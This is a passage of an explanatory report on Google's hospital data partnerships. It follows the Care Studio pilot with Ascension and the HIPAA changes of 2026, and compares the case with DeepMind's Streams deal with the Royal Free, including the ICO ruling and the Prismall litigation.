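The inquiries did not stop the pilot. By early 2021, a small group of clinicians in Nashville, Tennessee, and Jacksonville, Florida, had tested the tool, now called Care Studio, for data quality and safety. That February, the companies expanded the pilot to more doctors and nurses in the two cities, who would use an early release alongside their existing systems while treating patients. MedCity News' *Google, Ascension expand pilot of health record search tool* put the number at about 250, while Modern Healthcare, excerpted in KFF Health News' *Ascension Says It's Expanding Test Of Controversial Google Tool*, reported roughly 200.

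The tool had also become more capable. Care Studio automatically converted measurements that hospital systems might record in different units, so that a doctor could compare blood pressure or glucose readings from several places. It could organise a patient's medications with their doses and prescription dates. Google wrote in *Our Care Studio pilot is expanding to more clinicians* that it had refined the display using Ascension's feedback. It promised that it never sold patient data and that nobody could use Care Studio data for advertising.

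Conrado said that Ascension's goal was to offer the tool to all its caregivers, but even 250 clinicians were fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 doctors and nurses in Ascension's hospitals. The companies had planned to reach four states by the end of 2019, but more than a year later they named sites in only two. The pandemic, the controversy or the difficulty of merging records from so many systems could explain the delay.

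Google also piloted Care Studio at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In August 2021, it broke up the Google Health division and moved its projects to other parts of the company. Feinberg left to run Cerner, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records. Nothing links the reorganisation to the federal inquiry.

Google also found another way to bring the technology to hospitals. In March 2022 it and Meditech, another supplier of health record systems, announced that they would build Google's search and summary functions into Meditech's software. This fits the Journal's report that Google had hoped to sell similar products to other health systems, but it is not evidence that Google also passed on Ascension's patient records. It is unclear whether Ascension ever offered Care Studio to all its caregivers.

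### HIPAA in late 2026

HHS announced the most substantial recent change to HIPAA's privacy rules on 16 November 2026, having proposed it in January 2021 (HHS, *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*). The new rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hospitals and insurers then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply.

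The rule is mainly about getting records to patients and those who care for them. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension of 30 days. They will also have to send electronic records to a patient's chosen health app free of charge. HHS told GAO that it wanted to remove obstacles to coordinating care while still protecting privacy.

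Some contracts with business associates will need new wording, and Pennic notes that HHS has allowed extra time for that. But neither he nor GAO describes any new requirement that hospitals get patients' consent before sharing records with a contractor, so a hospital could still make an agreement like Ascension's.

Patients may even see slightly less paperwork about privacy. In 2021, HHS proposed to stop requiring hospitals to seek a signature acknowledging their privacy notice, and the pharmacists' association NCPA greeted the final rule with an article titled *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026). Patients would lose little protection, since the signature never gave consent, but they would lose one of the few moments when a hospital draws their attention to the notice.

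A separate proposal would affect contractors more directly. In January 2025 HHS published draft changes to HIPAA's security rules that would require business associates to certify in writing, at least once a year, that they had the required technical safeguards in place. The certificates would give a hospital in Ascension's position regular assurance about security, but would not show whether too many engineers could open patients' files. HHS has delayed its target for finishing the changes to July 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of them, probably the less controversial ones (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

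### Bills for the companies HIPAA does not reach

In Congress, the senators who questioned Nightingale have mostly tried to regulate companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. Klobuchar and Murkowski used their letter to Azar to promote their Protecting Personal Health Data Act, which would have made HHS write privacy rules for health apps, wearable devices and home DNA tests. The bill did not become law, and it would have done little for Ascension's patients because Google was handling their records as a HIPAA contractor.

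Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would place duties similar to HIPAA's on companies that collect health information through apps and wearables. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Both bills address a gap in HIPAA, which regulates only particular organisations, so a medical record can lose its protection when it is sent elsewhere. A hospital and its contractors must protect a patient's test results. If the patient has the same results sent to an app of their own choosing, HIPAA usually does not cover the app developer's copy, because the developer is neither a hospital nor a hospital's contractor. The developer can often write its own privacy promises, but it must keep them because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive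 practices. Some states also have stricter laws.

The November 2026 rule will probably send more records outside HIPAA's protection. It defines a "personal health application" as one that hospitals, insurers and their contractors do not manage, and it makes transfers to such apps free. Patients gain convenience and a choice about where their records go, a choice Ascension's patients did not have. Patients using these apps may not realise that HIPAA's restrictions apply to the hospital but not to the app.

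HIPAA covers some of the health records Google holds, but not all. When Google held records for Ascension, HIPAA limited what it could do with them. In 2026, Google also offers a consumer service called Google Health, the name of its old division. HIPAA would ordinarily not cover records that people add to this service themselves, even if the records came from an Ascension hospital.

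## How does it compare with DeepMind and the Royal Free?

In 2015 a London hospital trust gave DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients without telling the patients. The case closely resembles Nightingale, but the legal result was different. The trust relied on patients' implied consent, and the British regulator ruled that this did not cover testing a new app.

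### The agreement and the app

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs hospitals in Britain's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS). In July 2015 its clinicians approached DeepMind about software for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The result was Streams, a phone app for clinicians. According to the High Court's *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a judgment in a later damages claim, Streams tracked patients' levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and sent an alert if an NHS decision tree detected a worrying change. The decision tree used no AI. Streams also displayed records that clinicians had previously had to collect from several hospital systems, much as EHR Search did for Ascension.

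Google UK and the trust signed an information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. It covered kidney alerts as well as diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In October the trust redirected an existing live data feed to DeepMind and sent up to four years of older records. Messages in the feed could include a patient's name, address, date of birth, admissions, test results and sometimes clinicians' notes. DeepMind kept the data on servers in a British data centre, separate from its other data.

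### Disclosure and criticism

DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held or that they identified patients. On 29 April, New Scientist revealed the extent of the data. The trust had not told patients or let them opt out before the transfer, and it did not publicise an opt-out until May.

The most detailed criticism came from Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hodson had broken the story at New Scientist, so he was not a detached observer. They argued that the agreement allowed much more than a kidney app, and that little in it supported DeepMind's promise never to link the records with Google's products. They also objected to the amount of data. The trust said acute kidney injury affected more than one in six inpatients, but the records covered everyone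 admitted over several years, including people who had never had the relevant blood test and people who had since died.

The one-in-six figure somewhat exaggerates the excess, because an app that detects a condition also has to monitor people who turn out not to have it. It also needs earlier results to spot a change. But Powles and Hodson offered a practical alternative, in which DeepMind would have retrieved a patient's history only after the patient had the blood test. They conceded that the trust's systems might not yet have been able to do this.

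DeepMind accepted some of these criticisms in July 2017, when it responded to the regulator's ruling. It wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that the first agreement should have been much more detailed and that not publicising the work in 2015 had been a mistake. It had replaced the agreement in 2016 and published the new one. DeepMind did not accept that it had used the records for anything other than Streams. Cían Hughes, a doctor central to developing the app, later told the High Court that the company had dropped the wider project and used the trust's data only for Streams. The claimant could not contradict him, but pointed out that he gave little detail about when or why the company had dropped the project.

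### Why implied consent failed

Under the English duty of confidence, hospital staff can share a patient's information with each other for direct care, meaning the care of that individual patient, without asking each time. The law treats the patient's consent as implied. The trust argued that this covered Streams because clinicians would use the app to treat people.

Fiona Caldicott disagreed. She was then the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential patient information. Her letter to the trust, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), distinguished between developing a technology and using it. Development was not direct care, even if the finished product would provide it. Implied consent also had to match what patients could reasonably expect, and she did not believe it had when the trust shared the data.

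The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, reached the same conclusion on 3 July 2017. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO wrote to the trust that a patient who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years, for example, would not have expected a third party to have access to their records to test a phone app. Most of the 1.6 million patients were probably in a similar position, since they had no kidney injury for Streams to detect and testing it did nothing for their care.

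The ICO also held that the trust had not shown why it needed to provide so many records. Patients could not use their legal right to object, because they did not know about the processing. The agreement did too little to keep the data to a minimum.

DeepMind disputed the regulator's account of the testing. Hughes said that engineers had built the app using invented patients, and that real records were used only in the last round of tests, when clinicians compared the app's results with their own diagnoses for roughly 200 to 300 patients. The judge did not decide who was right. If Hughes was right, far fewer people had their records opened than the ruling implied, but the size of the transfer is harder to defend. The trust had handed over the records more than a year before Streams went live in February 2017. Hughes explained that redirecting the existing feed was more efficient than building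 a new one, and that the app had taken longer than expected.

The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. It asked the trust to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an audit (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in May 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that the testing had not breached confidentiality. Caldicott, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, objected that the auditors had judged confidentiality by the clinician's conscience when they should have judged it by what patients would reasonably expect. The ICO closed the case in July 2019, satisfied that the trust had done what it promised.

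### Why the ruling fell on the trust

The Data Protection Act 1998 distinguished between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller bore the main legal duties. The ICO treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor, so it ruled against the trust alone.

Powles and Hodson had argued before the ruling that DeepMind was really a joint controller, because it had considerable discretion over how to store, structure and test the data. They saw no written evidence that it would act only on the trust's instructions. The High Court summarised the agreement in terms more favourable to DeepMind, saying it required the company to process data in line with those instructions.

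The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", because most of the ICO's criticisms would have applied even if the trust had built and tested the app itself. That is right about the legal basis, but it doesn't mean patients were wrong to care who received their records.

### Prismall v. Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind with backing from a litigation funder. He first brought a data protection claim, but dropped it in January 2022 after the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim against Google. That April he brought a new claim for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. In this kind of claim, the claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against any competing interest of the defendant.

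English procedure lets one person sue for many others only if they all have the "same interest" in the claim. The patients' circumstances varied widely, so Prismall's lawyers asked only for the minimum compensation every patient would be entitled to for losing control of their information. Evans (2024) explains in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* that this meant the judge had to test the weakest claim in the group. She imagined a patient who had attended once, for nothing sensitive, had suffered no distress and had already posted about the visit on social media. That patient had no realistic prospect of winning, so in May 2023 the High Court struck out the claim for everyone.

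The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), it accepted that patients normally, but not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes. Prismall proposed a narrower definition of the group, but this still included people who had published the relevant information themselves. The court added that a claim of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring". 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) suggests that the ruling probably marked the end of such group claims in information law.

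Neither court ruled that the transfer was lawful, and the appeal court in Dinerstein's American case also left that question open. Prismall had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free and might have had a stronger case suing only for himself, but few people would pay for a lawsuit to recover a modest sum.

### The two cases side by side

| | Royal Free and DeepMind | Ascension and Google |
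|---|---|---|
| Main legal responsibility | The trust, as data controller | Ascension, as covered entity; Google also had direct duties as a business associate |
| Legal basis | Implied consent for direct care, which the ICO rejected for testing | HIPAA's permission to share records with a contractor |
| Patients | About 1.6 million | Up to 50 million planned; the companies never published the number transferred |
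| Notice to patients | None before the transfer | A general privacy notice, but nothing specific about the project |
| Purpose | Kidney alerts, under an agreement that allowed wider uses | Cloud storage, office software and a search tool |
| How the facts came out | DeepMind's partial announcement, then New Scientist | The Wall Street Journal, then a whistleblower |
| What the regulator published | Its findings and the trust's undertaking | No known findings |
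| What happened to the product | In use from 2017; the trust had stopped using it by January 2023 | Piloted as Care Studio; Google later worked with Meditech on similar functions |

In both cases a hospital sent identifiable records in bulk to a company in the Google group, and the law made the hospital responsible for informing patients. Neither told its patients about the company's role beforehand.

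The British legal test was whether patients would reasonably have expected their records to be used in this way, so the lack of notice helped to make the testing unlawful. Under HIPAA, patients' expectations hardly mattered once Ascension had a suitable contract and Google kept to it. Storing Ascension's records on Google's servers would probably have raised little difficulty in Britain either, since a data controller could hire a processor. The search pilot might have raised more, because Google's engineers adjusted their software on real patients' records. By Caldicott's reasoning, that was development, even if it later benefited patients. If Hughes's account is correct, DeepMind was more cautious on this point, because it developed Streams on synthetic data.

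Google had a better reason than DeepMind to hold every patient's records. Ascension was moving its whole data warehouse to the cloud, while DeepMind was supplying an app for one condition. DeepMind also had ambitions beyond the app. In January 2016 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the trust, in which they envisaged a wide-ranging research partnership and made the Royal Free a "key development site" for future projects. Powles and Hodson believed that DeepMind mainly wanted data for machine learning. The memorandum supports their view of DeepMind's ambitions, but it was not legally binding and does not show that DeepMind trained any models on these records.

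The public also learned more about the London agreement because the Royal Free is a public body. A freedom of information request uncovered the memorandum. Ascension is a private organisation, so journalists have had to ask the US health department for its correspondence with the companies instead.

Public ownership also raised the question of who should profit from the data. *Big Data and Public-Private Partnerships in Healthcare and Research* (Ballantyne and Stewart, 2019) quotes John Bell, who led a government-commissioned review of the life sciences industry, as saying that the value was in the data and that taxpayers owned it. On that view, the NHS should receive a share of the profits or free use of the product. The American dispute about revenue mostly concerned whether Ascension would use the data to bill patients for more tests.

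### When Streams moved to Google

In November 2018 DeepMind's parent group announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health. Royal Free London says it replaced its DeepMind contracts with new ones in September 2019, two months before the Journal revealed Nightingale.

DeepMind had assured the public in 2016 that the trust's data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Streams was now a Google product, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of that promise. However, the trust still controlled the data, and moving the team did not necessarily mean that anyone combined patients' records with Google accounts.

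This gave people a recent reason to distrust Google's assurance that it would not combine Ascension's records with its consumer data. The Nightingale promise had a firmer basis, since Google said it was in the contract. It is harder to show that Streams influenced the American reaction, because members of Congress already had a reason to distrust Google in its record with its own users' privacy.

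The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, by which time the app had produced an estimated 52,000 alerts. Nightingale became public the same month, but nothing suggests that the two events were connected.

### Would openness have prevented the controversy?

Google's ten-year agreement with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, attracted much less criticism than Nightingale, although the two became public within about two months of each other. *Social license for the use of big data in the COVID-19 era* (Shaw, Sethi and Cassel, 2020) attributes the difference to Mayo and Google's transparency in announcing their collaboration before sharing any data. It cites an earlier article by Wachter and Cassel for this explanation, but Cassel co-wrote both, so the earlier article is not independent support.

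Openness probably helped, but Mayo's promise to de-identify the data it sent for product development may also have reassured patients. DeepMind's later NHS research agreements don't isolate the effect of openness either. In July 2016, DeepMind announced a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital involving a million eye scans. Powles and Hodson thought the project avoided many of the questions raised by the Royal Free deal. DeepMind was clear about how many scans it would receive and why, but the scans were also anonymised.

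Announcing a partnership evidently offers little protection from controversy if the announcement leaves out what patients are likely to mind. DeepMind announced the Streams app two months before New Scientist's report, and the early reception was enthusiastic. The controversy began when people learned how much identifiable data the company held. Google's July 2019 remark to investors about Ascension was similarly incomplete.

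It would be more informative to know how people react when a hospital tells them plainly that it will share their named records. Powles and Hodson describe a 2015 project in and around Bristol, called Connecting Care, whose organisers wrote to everyone in the area to explain which bodies would share their records and why, and let them opt out. The project shows that notice on this scale was possible, but it linked organisations that were providing care, and people might have reacted very differently to a letter naming Google.
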